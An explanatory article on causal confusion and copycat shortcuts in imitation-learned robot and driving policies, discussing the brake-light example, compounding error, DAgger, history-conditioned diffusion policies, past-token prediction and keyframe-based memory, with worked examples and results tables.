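# Causal confusion and spurious shortcuts in learned policies and in models of human behaviour

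## What causal confusion is

Causal confusion is a fault in machine-learning systems that learn to make decisions by imitating an expert. The system trains on records of what the expert observed and then did, and learns to predict the actions from the observations. It is causally confused when its predictions rely on things that correlate with the expert's decisions but didn't cause them. Such a system can predict the recorded decisions almost perfectly and still fail when it has to make decisions itself. Some papers call this fault "causal misidentification".

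The usual illustration is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two neural networks learn to drive from video of a human driver. One receives video of the windshield and dashboard, and the other receives the same video with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low error on the training data, but only the network with the masked video drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on. That rule is nearly always right in the recordings, but the light is an effect of braking. When the network itself drives, the light stays off because nobody has pressed the brake, so the network doesn't brake even for a pedestrian in the road. De Haan and colleagues treat the worse performance of the network with more information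 as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

### Learning to act from recordings

A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Here the policy is learned, and is usually a neural network. The simplest way to learn one is *behavioural cloning*, which involves collecting pairs of an observation x and the expert's action a, then adjusting the policy π to minimise the average difference between its output π(x) and a. This is ordinary supervised learning, which is also used to train programs to label photographs.

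The trouble starts when the policy takes over. A run in which the learned policy itself acts and meets the consequences is a *rollout*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes the probability of a whole run as a product, which in the present notation is

p(run) = p(x₀) · π(a₀ | x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁, a₁) · …

The factors alternate between the policy, which picks an action, and the world, which produces the next situation. When the learner's policy replaces the expert's, the world's factors keep their form, but they now depend on different actions, so different situations result. A difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use is called a *distribution shift*. For a photo-labelling program, a shift occurs when someone gives it a new kind of photograph, but a policy can cause one through its own actions.

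There are therefore two ways to score a policy, and they can give different results. *Open-loop evaluation* compares the policy's predictions with recorded actions and never lets it act. *Closed-loop evaluation* lets the policy act and scores the resulting rollouts. (Robotics papers also use "open-loop" to mean executing a whole *action chunk*, a sequence of several future actions predicted at once, without taking new observations in between.) Open-loop evaluation is appealing because each rollout on a real robot takes minutes of attention and a reset by hand. But according to earlier work, open-loop scores are a weak guide to how well a policy performs when it acts. That work prompted *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), which compared such scores with 930 rollouts on a low-cost robot arm. The study found that the loss and the actual error in the predicted actions moved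 in opposite directions for two common families of policy, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise.

### Why the wrong cue predicts so well

De Haan and colleagues explain the brake light with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. The graph splits the observation at one moment into parts, such as the pedestrian, the lane markings and the dashboard light. Arrows run to the expert's action from the few parts the driver reacts to. No arrow runs to the action from the other parts, which de Haan and colleagues call nuisance variables. Arrows also run from the previous situation and the previous action to every part of the current observation. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is probably still there, and a driver who was braking has switched on the light. The light and the current decision to brake therefore have a common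 cause in the recent past, so they are correlated in the recordings although neither causes the other.

A *confounder* is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. In the brake light example, the confounder is the past. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), people teach a robot to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl, and the robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl. The confounder is whoever laid the table. The pairing can survive the robot's own movements, but it breaks when somebody puts the bowl away. Both the brake light and the bowl are *shortcuts*, cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not under changed conditions.

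Telling a shortcut from a cause requires distinguishing between observing a variable's value and setting it. An *intervention*, written do(X), sets the variable X from outside and removes every arrow into X from the graph. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use the example of a lawn sprinkler. Finding it running is evidence about the season, and therefore about rain, but switching it on by hand is evidence about neither.

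The two kinds of probability can even favour different treatments. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic where patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment A to patients above 0.8 and treatment B to the rest. Patients recover on A if their age is below 0.4. On B the limit is lower, here taken to be 0.2. In the records, nobody on A recovers, because they are all too old, while a quarter of those on B do. But if everyone got A, 40 per cent would recover, compared with 20 per cent if everyone got B. Age is the confounder, and someone relying only on the records would choose the worse treatment.

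We can also illustrate the car example with invented numbers. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 video frames in every 200, in a single spell, and the light in each frame shows what the brake pedal was doing one frame earlier. The rule "brake exactly when the light is on" is then wrong on the first frame of each spell, when the driver is already braking but the light is still off, and on the first frame after the spell, when the driver has stopped braking but the light is still on. Two errors in 200 frames make the rule 99 per cent accurate. The driver brakes in 19 of the 20 frames with the light on, so p(brake | light on) is 95 per cent. Now suppose a mechanic wires the light to stay on permanently. The driver never looked at the light and still brakes in 20 frames out of 200, so p(brake | do(light on)) is 10 per cent.

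For some purposes, such as guessing from a photograph whether the driver is braking, the 95 per cent is the right number. The light is excellent evidence, and a program that uses it will do just as well on new photographs of the same driver. Ordinary supervised learning can tolerate such correlates when the test data come from the same source as the training data, because the same correlations hold in both. In a rollout, however, the policy's own output decides whether the light comes on. A car that follows the 99 per cent rule and starts with the light off will never brake, and if something turns the light on once, the car will never stop braking.

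### A dispute about the word "causal"

De Haan and colleagues conclude that, to withstand distribution shift, a policy should get p(action | do(observation)) right for any observation one might set. They prove, under mild assumptions, that this requires knowing which parts of the observation are true causes. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, object that confounding is the wrong diagnosis. Taken alone, the light predicts different actions when it is observed than when it is set. But if the policy receives everything the expert reacted to, then p(action | observation) and p(action | do(observation)) are the same for any full observation that the recordings contain.

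In the invented example, the recordings do contain frames with a pedestrian ahead and the light off, in which the driver brakes, and frames with a clear road and the light on, in which she does not. A learner that fitted those frames too would learn that braking depends on the road and not on the light. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to limited data or to a model that cannot represent the expert's rule. The remaining error falls on the frames that matter. In the example, the 1 per cent of frames the learner gets wrong are all ones in which the driver starts or stops braking.

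The objection seems right about the graph, at least when nothing is hidden from the learner, but causal confusion still occurs in practice. The objection's guarantee requires data on every combination of cues, and a competent expert produces few of the unusual ones, however long the recording runs. Both sides agree that the problem is worse when the expert reacts to something the learner never observes, because then even unlimited data would not help. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats that as a separate problem and reserves the term "causal confusion" for misleading cues that the learner does observe.

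### What it is not

Causal confusion differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on fresh ones from the same source. The 99 per cent rule would predict well on any amount of new footage from the same source. De Haan and colleagues' policies had close to zero error on held-out recordings but still performed poorly in control. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, ruled out overfitting by training simulated robot arms on an endless stream of freshly generated demonstrations. Giving a policy the recent past as well as the present (making it a *history-conditioned policy*) lowered its prediction error but could make it worse at the task. They regard causal confusion as one of two open explanations, the other being that a policy with more inputs has more ways to meet something unfamiliar. In other experiments, performance held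 steady or improved while the loss on held-out data got worse, so overfitting, at least as measured by that loss, is not a reliable sign of failure.

The second related problem is *compounding error*. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the situations in the demonstrations, not on those the policy's own mistakes produce. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, after which the robot faces a view it never trained on. It is then more likely to err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the worst case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes in a run of T steps, because it can err at any step and each error can spoil all the steps that follow. If ε is 1 per cent and T is 100, that is 100 mistakes,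 one at every step, whereas independent errors would have produced one in the whole run.

Small errors can compound until a car drifts off the road, even if its policy attends to exactly what the expert attended to. Conversely, the car that relies on its brake light fails in a situation familiar from the recordings, where every spell of braking begins with a pedestrian ahead and the light off. In practice the two problems make each other worse. A car that has learned to rely on its own brake light soon sits motionless on an empty road, which the driver never did. De Haan and colleagues suspect that much of what people attribute to distribution shift is causal confusion, while Spencer and colleagues see causal confusion as an especially visible case of distribution shift.

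The standard remedy for compounding error is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it that way. In each round, the learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner reached with the correct action, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. Ross and colleagues, who devised DAgger, prove that under suitable conditions the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, rather than to T², though the expert must keep supplying labels.

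### Two ways to be wrong about a person

A cloned driving policy is also a model of the driver. Other systems are built only to predict people. A *human-behaviour model* is a model trained or prompted to predict what a person will choose, and it can go wrong in two ways that look alike in the records.

Suppose an operator allows or blocks a program's actions, and a model learns from the log to predict those decisions. In the log, the operator blocks far more actions in the afternoon. Perhaps risky jobs happen to run then, and the operator judges each one by its content, but the model has learned to predict from the time of day. The model then relies on a cue the operator did not use, as in the brake light example. If a risky job is moved to the morning, the model will predict approval where the operator would refuse.

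Or perhaps the operator is tired and irritable after lunch and blocks things that would have passed at ten o'clock. A model that uses the time of day to predict the operator's decisions is then correct, and its predictions will hold up when the schedule changes, as long as the operator stays the same. But the model has also copied the operator's reliance on a poor cue, which matters a good deal if anyone means to use it in the operator's place.

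Accuracy on the log cannot separate the two cases, but an intervention can. The test is to give the operator the same request in the morning and in the afternoon and see whether the answer changes. The model needs correcting if the answer stays the same. If the answer changes, a more accurate model of this operator would only reproduce their bad afternoon decisions more closely.

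## How policies come to repeat their own past actions

A policy can infer what the driver was doing a moment ago even without a brake light on the dashboard. If the speedometer reads zero, the driver was probably braking, and two successive video frames are enough to work out how the car is moving. Engineers often give a policy several past observations because a single frame leaves out things a driver needs to know, such as the speed of the car in front or the presence of a cyclist who has just disappeared behind a van. The observations given to such a history-conditioned policy also contain evidence of the expert's past actions.

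Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the resulting fault the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. A *copycat policy* mostly repeats the previous action, because successive expert actions are usually alike. In their example, a car is waiting at a red light. As with the brake light on the dashboard, the shortcut is wrong only on the recorded frame where the driver switches from brake to throttle, but a car that relied on it would never pull away.

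Wen and colleagues expect policies to repeat past actions when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from the observation history. If the expert's actions changed at random from step to step, copying the last action would not help predict the next one. A policy that receives one still image and no speed reading usually cannot recover its past actions.

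Both conditions are common in driving. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the steering and acceleration commands changed between steps in 100 hours of simulated driving. On a scale from −1 to 1, the combined change was below about 0.03 in 69 per cent of steps and above about 0.3 in only 9 per cent. Past actions can be recovered from the observations because the view at each step depends on what the driver did just before. A network can therefore predict the current action by working out the previous one and adjusting it slightly or not at all.

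In a rollout, the previous action is the policy's own, so after a wrong action the policy bases its next one on that mistake. This fault still occurs in recent work such as *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of agile drone flight in which a cloned policy had a median error of 0.02 metres per second on held-out recordings but completed none of its 60 missions.

### A pedestrian and an unreliable camera

An invented example shows why training favours copying the previous action. A road is either clear or has a pedestrian in the way, and at each time step there is a 1 per cent chance that this changes. The driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is there. The learner receives the driver's previous action and a camera reading that is correct 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors at each step.

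A rule that copies the previous action is wrong only when the road has just changed, which is 1 per cent of recorded steps. A rule that trusts the camera is wrong on 5 per cent. It might seem that a clever learner could beat both by copying most of the time and switching when the camera disagrees. Take the case where the driver was not braking a step ago and the camera now reports a pedestrian. Before the report, the odds that someone has just stepped out are 0.01 to 0.99. The report is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely with a pedestrian there as without one. The odds that the driver is now braking are therefore

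19 × 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.19,

or a probability of about 16 per cent. "Not braking" is still the better guess. The opposite case, where the driver was braking and the camera reports a clear road, works out the same way. The most accurate predictor available to this learner ignores the camera and copies, and neither more recordings nor a larger network would change that.

When the learned policy drives, starting in motion on a clear road, its previous action is "not braking", so it does not brake at the first step or any later one. A pedestrian appears after 100 steps on average, and the car keeps going. In the long run the road is blocked half the time, so the policy is wrong on half of all steps, while the camera-based rule would still be wrong on only 5 per cent.

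The calculation fails in the rollout because the factor 0.01/0.99 no longer applies. It assumes that the road was clear a step earlier, which was certain in the recordings whenever the driver was not braking. The learner's own failure to brake is not evidence that the road was clear. If the car has been rolling for a long time without braking, the odds of a pedestrian are about even before the camera reports anything, and a sighting raises them to 19 to 1. The right probability of braking is then 95 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the same inputs in the recordings.

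This assumes that the policy always takes the most likely action. A policy that sampled actions from its predicted probabilities would brake about 16 per cent of the time when it saw a pedestrian, so it would take six or seven steps on average to respond. Chuang and colleagues describe both outcomes, with some copycat cars braking late and others not braking at all.

With a perfect camera, the camera rule makes no errors, while copying is still wrong on 1 per cent of steps. Copying is more accurate in this example whenever the camera errs more often than the driver changes action. With a camera that is right 99.5 per cent of the time, the odds of braking after a sighting are about 2 to 1, so the best predictor brakes. Recording at a higher frame rate can therefore make the problem worse. If each step is half as long, the driver changes action on only about 0.5 per cent of steps, so copying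 becomes more accurate relative to a camera with the same error rate per frame.

Even with a perfect camera, a network trained on few changes of action, or not trained for long, may settle for copying.

### The early experiments

Spencer and colleagues trace the observation to 2006, when researchers noticed it in the steering of an off-road robot. In 2019, de Haan and colleagues ran controlled tests on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action among the inputs. In the games, they printed that action as a small number in the corner of the screen. In the other two tasks, they added it to the list of measurements and gave the comparison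 network random noise in its place.

Networks that did not see the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, but those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action had a lower prediction error but also a lower score. The previous action was a good predictor of the expert's next action, carrying 0.65 bits of information about it in MountainCar, compared with 0.38 and 0.71 bits for the two true causes. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) later used the same printed number in 27 Atari games to test remedies.

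In these tasks, unlike the pedestrian example, the learner can observe what the expert reacted to, so it can learn a better rule than copying the previous action. Whether it does so can therefore depend on how well the network is trained, as Spencer and colleagues found. They repeated the MountainCar test with 25 demonstrations, stronger optimisation and different networks. The policy scored −105 with the previous action and −108 without it, against −100 for the expert, so the extra input did no harm. On two simulated walking robots, the average reward was 13 and 17 per cent lower with the previous action, but the results varied too much between runs to rule out chance. De Haan and colleagues' tests therefore show that a past action can mislead a network, but not that it usually will.

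Wen and colleagues hid velocities from six simulated robots, so a policy needed at least two observations to tell how its robot was moving. They trained a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. The network's error was between 3 and 38 times smaller for the cloned policies than for the experts, which suggests that the clones were relying on their own past actions. However, a clone that merely smooths out an expert's random jitter would also be more predictable. One cloned walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones of a running robot never moved from their starting position.

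Yet history helped in five of the six tasks. The walking robot's average reward rose from 363 with one observation to 592 with two, though the expert's was 2,428. A policy can evidently copy its past actions without showing the symptom that de Haan and colleagues treat as telltale, worse performance with more information.

The best-known evidence from driving comes from Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They used behavioural cloning to train a policy on 2.5 million frames of the built-in driver in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policy received the view through the windscreen and an overhead sketch of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions the sketch also showed the car's own recent positions, and their spacing shows how fast the car has been going. The sketch either turned with the car or kept north at the top.

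| Overhead sketch | Own past positions | "Perplexity" on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Turns with car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North at top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North at top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

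An intervention here means that the game's own driver took over after the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds. The perplexity figures are average negative log-likelihoods, not perplexities in the usual sense, which cannot fall below 1. Lower is better for both measures. If the logarithms are natural, the history raised the typical probability that the policy gave to the expert's action from 37 to 43 per cent. The policy predicted the expert's actions better, but the car covered about half the distance between interventions and collided about twice as often.

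De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows and call them strong evidence that causal confusion is widespread in realistic settings. Wang and colleagues themselves blame behavioural cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data. Copying would produce this pattern, which appears with both kinds of sketch, although the collision counts vary widely between runs. But nobody changed only the drawn positions, which would have shown directly whether the policy relied on them.

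Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a related fault in policies that received no history, only one camera image and the car's current speed. In recorded driving, a car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stationary in the next frame, so low speed predicts that the car won't accelerate. Cars driven by the cloned policies stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues called this the *inertia problem*, and attributed a failed trip to it if the car had been stationary for at least eight seconds when time ran out.

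Such failures became more common with more training data in some conditions. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no traffic, policies trained on 10 hours of driving ran out of time on 4 per cent of trips, and policies trained on 100 hours did so on 42 per cent. The 100-hour policies also ran more of the red lights there (78 per cent, against 64), so the longer waits were not due to greater obedience to traffic lights. In the familiar town, timeouts stayed at about 3 per cent or below, and on empty streets in the new town with familiar weather they fell from 13 to 8 per cent. Training the network to also predict the car's speed reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

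Codevilla and colleagues suspect that long recordings mostly add more ordinary driving, which strengthens the false correlation faster than rare events can weaken it. They may be right, but more data can also hurt for other reasons. Park and Levine trained simulated robot arms on 10,000 and on 50,000 demonstrations from the same source, using policies that received only the current state. On one task, policies trained on the larger set performed slightly but reliably worse, and making the network four times as large did not remove the effect. Park and Levine have no settled explanation for it.

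### When more data is enough

The pedestrian example and the MountainCar test need different remedies, because more recordings may be enough to fix one but would not help the other. Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes by what it takes to keep errors from compounding. They assume unlimited recordings so that a shortage of data does not obscure the comparison. As before, T is the number of steps in a run and ε is the learner's error rate in the situations the expert encounters.

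| Regime | Assumptions | Most mistakes behavioural cloning can make | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The learner can represent the expert's rule exactly | None, once ε reaches zero | More data and a flexible enough model |
| Goldilocks | The learner cannot match the expert, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the learner will reach | TCε or T²ε, whichever is smaller | Recorded demonstrations and a simulator |
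| Hard | The learner cannot match the expert, and the expert never visits some of the situations the learner will reach | T²ε | An expert who can answer queries, as in DAgger |

C is the largest ratio, across all situations, between the share of time the learner spends in a situation and the share the expert spent in it. If C is finite, the expert's recordings contain at least some guidance for every situation the learner reaches. In the hard regime, C is infinite because the learner reaches situations the expert never did. For instance, a driver who never leaves the road provides no examples of getting back onto it. If one wrong move makes recovery impossible, no method can keep mistakes from growing with T² in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert.

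In the Goldilocks regime, the training procedure runs the current policy in a simulator to estimate how much more often the policy meets each situation than the expert did. It gives the matching recorded frames that much more weight, retrains the policy, and repeats the process. This requires no new input from the expert. If the estimated weights are accurate, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T.

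Spencer and colleagues place the standard simulated benchmarks in the easy regime because carefully trained behavioural cloning performed close to the expert on nearly all of them. They speculate that many real problems are in the Goldilocks regime. This would require experts to make enough small errors, or meet enough odd situations, for their recordings to cover the learner's mistakes. Even then, C can be very large, though finite.

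The car that relied on its brake light belongs in the easy regime, provided its camera showed everything the driver reacted to. The pedestrian example belongs in the Goldilocks regime. Its learner cannot match the driver because the camera makes errors, but the recordings contain every combination of previous action and road, including "not braking, pedestrian ahead", which occurs on the 0.5 per cent of steps where someone has just stepped out. The copycat car spends half its time in that situation, so C is 0.5/0.005, or 100. With ε at 0.01, the limit TCε equals T, which would allow a mistake at all T steps, and the copycat makes one on half of them.

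Reweighting works in this case. If each recorded frame with "not braking, pedestrian ahead" counts 100 times, the odds of braking after a sighting rise from 0.19 to 19, and the retrained learner brakes. The weights must depend on whether a pedestrian was really there, which can be learned from the simulator or from the driver's recorded action. Weights based on the camera's report alone would increase true and false sightings equally and leave the odds at 0.19. Once further rounds have done the same for frames in which the driver had been braking, the learner follows the camera. Its error is then 5 per cent both on the original recordings, where the copycat's is 1 per cent, and when driving, where the copycat's is 50 per cent.

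## Whether history still harms current robot policies

Most of the policies described so far output one best guess at each step, but current robot policies usually work differently. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes into an action chunk. *Flow matching* is a similar method in which the network predicts the direction in which to move the numbers. Because the starting numbers are random, such a policy can produce any of several good solutions to a task, whereas a *regression policy*, which minimises the average error of a single prediction, tends to output a compromise between them.

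According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), most of the large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements use only the current observation, with no history. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, and policies trained on them can rely on cues that do not cause the right action. But some tasks need memory. A robot adding two spoonfuls of sugar to a coffee cannot see how many it has already added, and a robot looking for a key has to remember which drawers it has opened. Researchers have therefore kept trying to add history, and they disagree about how much it harms performance and why.

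### What extra information guarantees

In principle, extra information should never hurt. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSSP*, prove a version of this for diffusion policies. In training, the computer adds random noise to an expert's action, and the network has to work out what the noise was. The loss is the average squared error of its answer. Let L\*(o) be the lowest expected loss that any network could reach from the current observation o, and L\*(h) the lowest it could reach from the whole history h, which includes o. A network that receives h can always ignore everything except o, so L\*(h) cannot exceed L\*(o). The difference between them is

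L\*(o) − L\*(h) = E‖f(h) − f(o)‖²,

where f(h) and f(o) are the best possible noise predictions with and without the history, and E denotes the average. A squared distance is never negative. Guan and colleagues also prove that the difference is above zero exactly when the history carries information about the expert's action that the current observation lacks. One of their own tasks is an example. A robot must tap a target three times and then withdraw, and the scene looks almost the same before every tap.

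The guarantee covers only the expert's recordings. The pedestrian example in the previous section satisfies it, but giving the policy the driver's previous action lowers the error on the recordings while making the car drive worse. Guan and colleagues note that their propositions do not ensure successful training, better rollouts or a low error with limited data. If anything, the result is a reason for caution when interpreting experiments, because adding history should lower the loss whether or not the policy uses it well.

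### Diffusion policies that copy too little

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, tested whether newer policies still repeat their previous actions. They let each trained policy act, recorded what it did, and trained a small network to predict each action from earlier actions alone. They did the same with the expert's demonstrations. The *action predictability ratio* compares the two errors:

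ratio = (error in predicting the expert's actions) / (error in predicting the policy's actions).

If the small network's error is 0.02 for the expert and 0.01 for the policy, the ratio is 2. The policy's actions are then easier to predict from its earlier ones than the expert's are, which is a sign of copying. A ratio below 1 means that they are harder to predict than the expert's. The cloned robots that Wen and colleagues tested in 2020 would have had ratios well above 1.

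On three simulated manipulation tasks, regression policies with long histories again had ratios above 1, meaning that they depended more on earlier actions than the expert did. Diffusion policies had ratios far below 1 and depended on earlier actions roughly 10 to 100 times less than the expert did. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies have the opposite problem to copying, because they make too little use of their recent actions.

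Their success rates, in per cent, show the contrast more clearly. "No history" means the two latest frames, and "history" means the last 16 time steps. The last two tasks require the robot to remember something, such as where a block was before the robot moved it.

| Task | Diffusion, no history | Diffusion, history | Diffusion, history and past-token prediction | Regression, no history | Regression, history |
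|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 31 |
| Square | 79 | 17 | 89 | 19 | 78 |
| Tool hang | 51 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 40 |
| Transport | 60 | 0 | 67 | 48 | 51 |
| Return a block to its place | 28 | 20 | 98 | 43 | 100 |
| Long version of Square | 12 | 3 | 93 | 0 | 89 |

History lowered success on all six tasks for the diffusion policies, which did not copy, and raised it on five for the regression policies, which showed signs of copying. This is some evidence against the view that history is harmful because of copying.

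However, a low ratio is weaker evidence than a high one, because a robot that misses its grip and flails also produces unpredictable actions. The diffusion policies with plain history never succeeded at two of these tasks, so their low ratios may partly be a result of failure rather than its cause.

*Past-token prediction*, the method in the fourth column, trains the policy to output the actions of the past 16 steps as well as the coming ones, all from the same observations. This encourages the network to keep track of what the robot has been doing, so that the next action continues it. When Torne and colleagues increased the number of past actions to predict from one to eight and then to 16, the predictability ratio rose towards the expert's, and the success rate rose too. Averaged over the six tasks, diffusion policies succeeded 50 per cent of the time without history, 17 per cent with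 it, and 81 per cent with history and past-token prediction. On four tasks with real robots, the average was 15 per cent without history and 70 per cent with the full method. Policies given history without past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of those four tasks.

The policy's poor performance does not seem to have come from missing information. Even when Torne and colleagues gave it its previous 16 actions directly, it did badly without past-token prediction. The method can also be used while the robot is running. The policy generates several candidate sequences and carries out the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot did. Going from one candidate to five raised success by about 5 per cent on three difficult tasks.

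The training procedure may have caused some of the collapse with plain history. To save memory, Torne and colleagues trained the image-processing part of the network on two frames at a time, then froze it before adding the long history. When Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) froze that part in one of their own simulated tasks in *BPP*, the score fell from 55.5 to 43.5 per cent.

### Too many possible histories

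Sobol Mark and colleagues built three simulated tasks that no policy can solve without memory. In one, a robot has to type the password 1112134 on a grid of nine buttons whose order changes in every episode. Diffusion policies with plain history did not collapse on these tasks, but they performed much worse than policies that also received the true state, such as the number of buttons already pressed.

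These policies predicted actions in chunks of 50. When Sobol Mark and colleagues trained them to predict 10 instead, the score with plain history dropped sharply, while a policy that received the true number of pressed buttons lost little. To find out why, they trained a classifier to predict that number from the policy's internal features. The classifier did well on unseen expert recordings with either chunk length. On the policies' own rollouts, its error grew 7.2-fold with the short chunks, to nearly chance level, and 2.9-fold with the long ones.

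A policy trained to predict 50 actions but run for only 10 before taking a new observation still clearly beat the one trained to predict 10. Both policies observed the scene equally often, so the gain comes at least partly from what the network learns by predicting further ahead. Presumably the last movement predicts the next few actions much better than the fiftieth, so copying it reduces training error less when the policy has to predict all 50.

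Because the policy seemed to lose count of the buttons it had pressed, Sobol Mark and colleagues added a training objective that made the image-processing part of the network predict the true number. Counting accuracy improved on unseen expert recordings, but on rollouts it fell from 86 to 18 per cent, close to the 14 per cent expected from guessing among the seven possible counts. The share of buttons the robot pressed correctly also fell, from 56 to 19 per cent. The network had evidently learned a way of counting that worked only while an expert was in control.

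They conclude that the bottleneck is *coverage*, meaning how many of the possible histories the training data contain. If, for example, a frame could show any of 10 situations, there would be 10 possible current frames but 100,000 possible sequences of five. A few hundred demonstrations could cover all the frames but not all the sequences. Coverage is worse when the operators are skilled, because they seldom fumble and so their recordings contain few of the histories that a fumbling robot will produce.

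Big Picture Policies (BPP) shrinks the set of possible histories. For each task, a person writes a yes-or-no question about an event that matters, such as whether the robot has just picked up a mug. A general-purpose vision-language model answers it about once a second from the camera images. The policy receives the current observation and one *keyframe* from the start of each such event. A robot that misses the sugar three times before getting a spoonful has the same keyframes as one that succeeds on the first try. Each answer takes 3 to 5 seconds to arrive, so during training the policy receives no keyframes from the previous 3 seconds.

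The table gives results in per cent for a real two-armed robot. The puzzle row shows the average share of the task completed, because the robot rarely finished the whole task.

| Task | Current observation only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
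| Unstack and restack a puzzle | 6.5 | 21.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Swap mugs in a coffee machine | 0.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Average | 14.4 | 12.8 | 31.8 | 53.6 |

Plain history hurt performance on two tasks that can't be done reliably without memory. The samples are small (the drawer search had 18 trials per method, so 33.3 per cent is six successes), but BPP came first on all four tasks. Past-token prediction helped only where past movements reveal how far the task has progressed. A robot pulls its arm back from a drawer the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to grasp the key, so predicting that movement doesn't teach the policy to distinguish the two cases.

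Copying the previous action can explain little of the harm in these real-robot tests. The remembered frames were 3 to 8 seconds apart, and the robot acted 50 times a second, so the latest remembered frame was at least 150 actions old, probably too old to reveal the previous action. Yet the policies sometimes seemed to replay a demonstration whatever was in front of them. On the marshmallow task, one closed its gripper on nothing, then moved as if dropping a handful into the bowl. Poor coverage can account for this. In the recordings, a successful grasp usually came before the trip to the bowl, with too few exceptions for the policy to learn to check that it was holding anything.

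The amount of data also had the effect expected from this explanation. Sobol Mark and colleagues collected up to 900 demonstrations of the mug task from five operators. As they added demonstrations, the policy with plain history first got worse, then caught up with BPP.

### Unlimited demonstrations of the same kind

The experiments by Park and Levine seem to contradict that last result. In their simulations, history could lower success even though the policies trained on an endless stream of fresh demonstrations. Their benchmark, OCBench, consists of 28 tasks in which a simulated arm moves blocks, opens drawers or solves puzzles. A script generates the demonstrations by picking random waypoints for each phase of the task, joining them with smooth curves, and occasionally making a mistake and recovering. Park and Levine designed the script to resemble human operators, whose movements stay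 within a narrow band and depend on plans that the current state does not reveal.

The contradiction disappears if the variety of the data matters rather than the amount. Adding more recordings of similar movements still leaves other movements nearly absent from the data. The mug demonstrations, however, came from five people with different habits, so each new batch probably did widen the range. Park and Levine's result rules out a shortage of recordings but is still compatible with poor coverage. Their second explanation, that a policy with more inputs has more ways to encounter something unfamiliar, is close to the same idea.

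Park and Levine's history-conditioned policy may also have copied its previous action. It received the latest 25 states, at 50 per second, and could easily have inferred that action from them. Park and Levine did not alter those past states during a rollout to see whether the policy's next action changed.

Park and Levine examined why action chunks help so much. A policy that chose one action at a time from the current state failed almost completely on two tasks, while one that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. Choosing less often may help because it leaves fewer chances to go wrong. But a policy that chose at every step from a randomly delayed state, up to nine steps old, also performed strongly, so the number of choices is not the whole explanation. Chunks may also help because they can follow one of the demonstrator's plans to its end, whereas a step-by-step policy may keep switching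 between plans. When Park and Levine made the demonstrator's script pick a new plan at every step, the advantage of chunks shrank but did not vanish. Both reasons probably contribute. A policy that sees the past 25 states should also be able to stick to a plan, so its poor results are harder to explain.

Another of their experiments gave policies the same measurements on different scales, for instance with the position coordinates multiplied by 10 or by 0.1. A network can undo such a change, and training and validation losses were almost identical, but success rates differed substantially.

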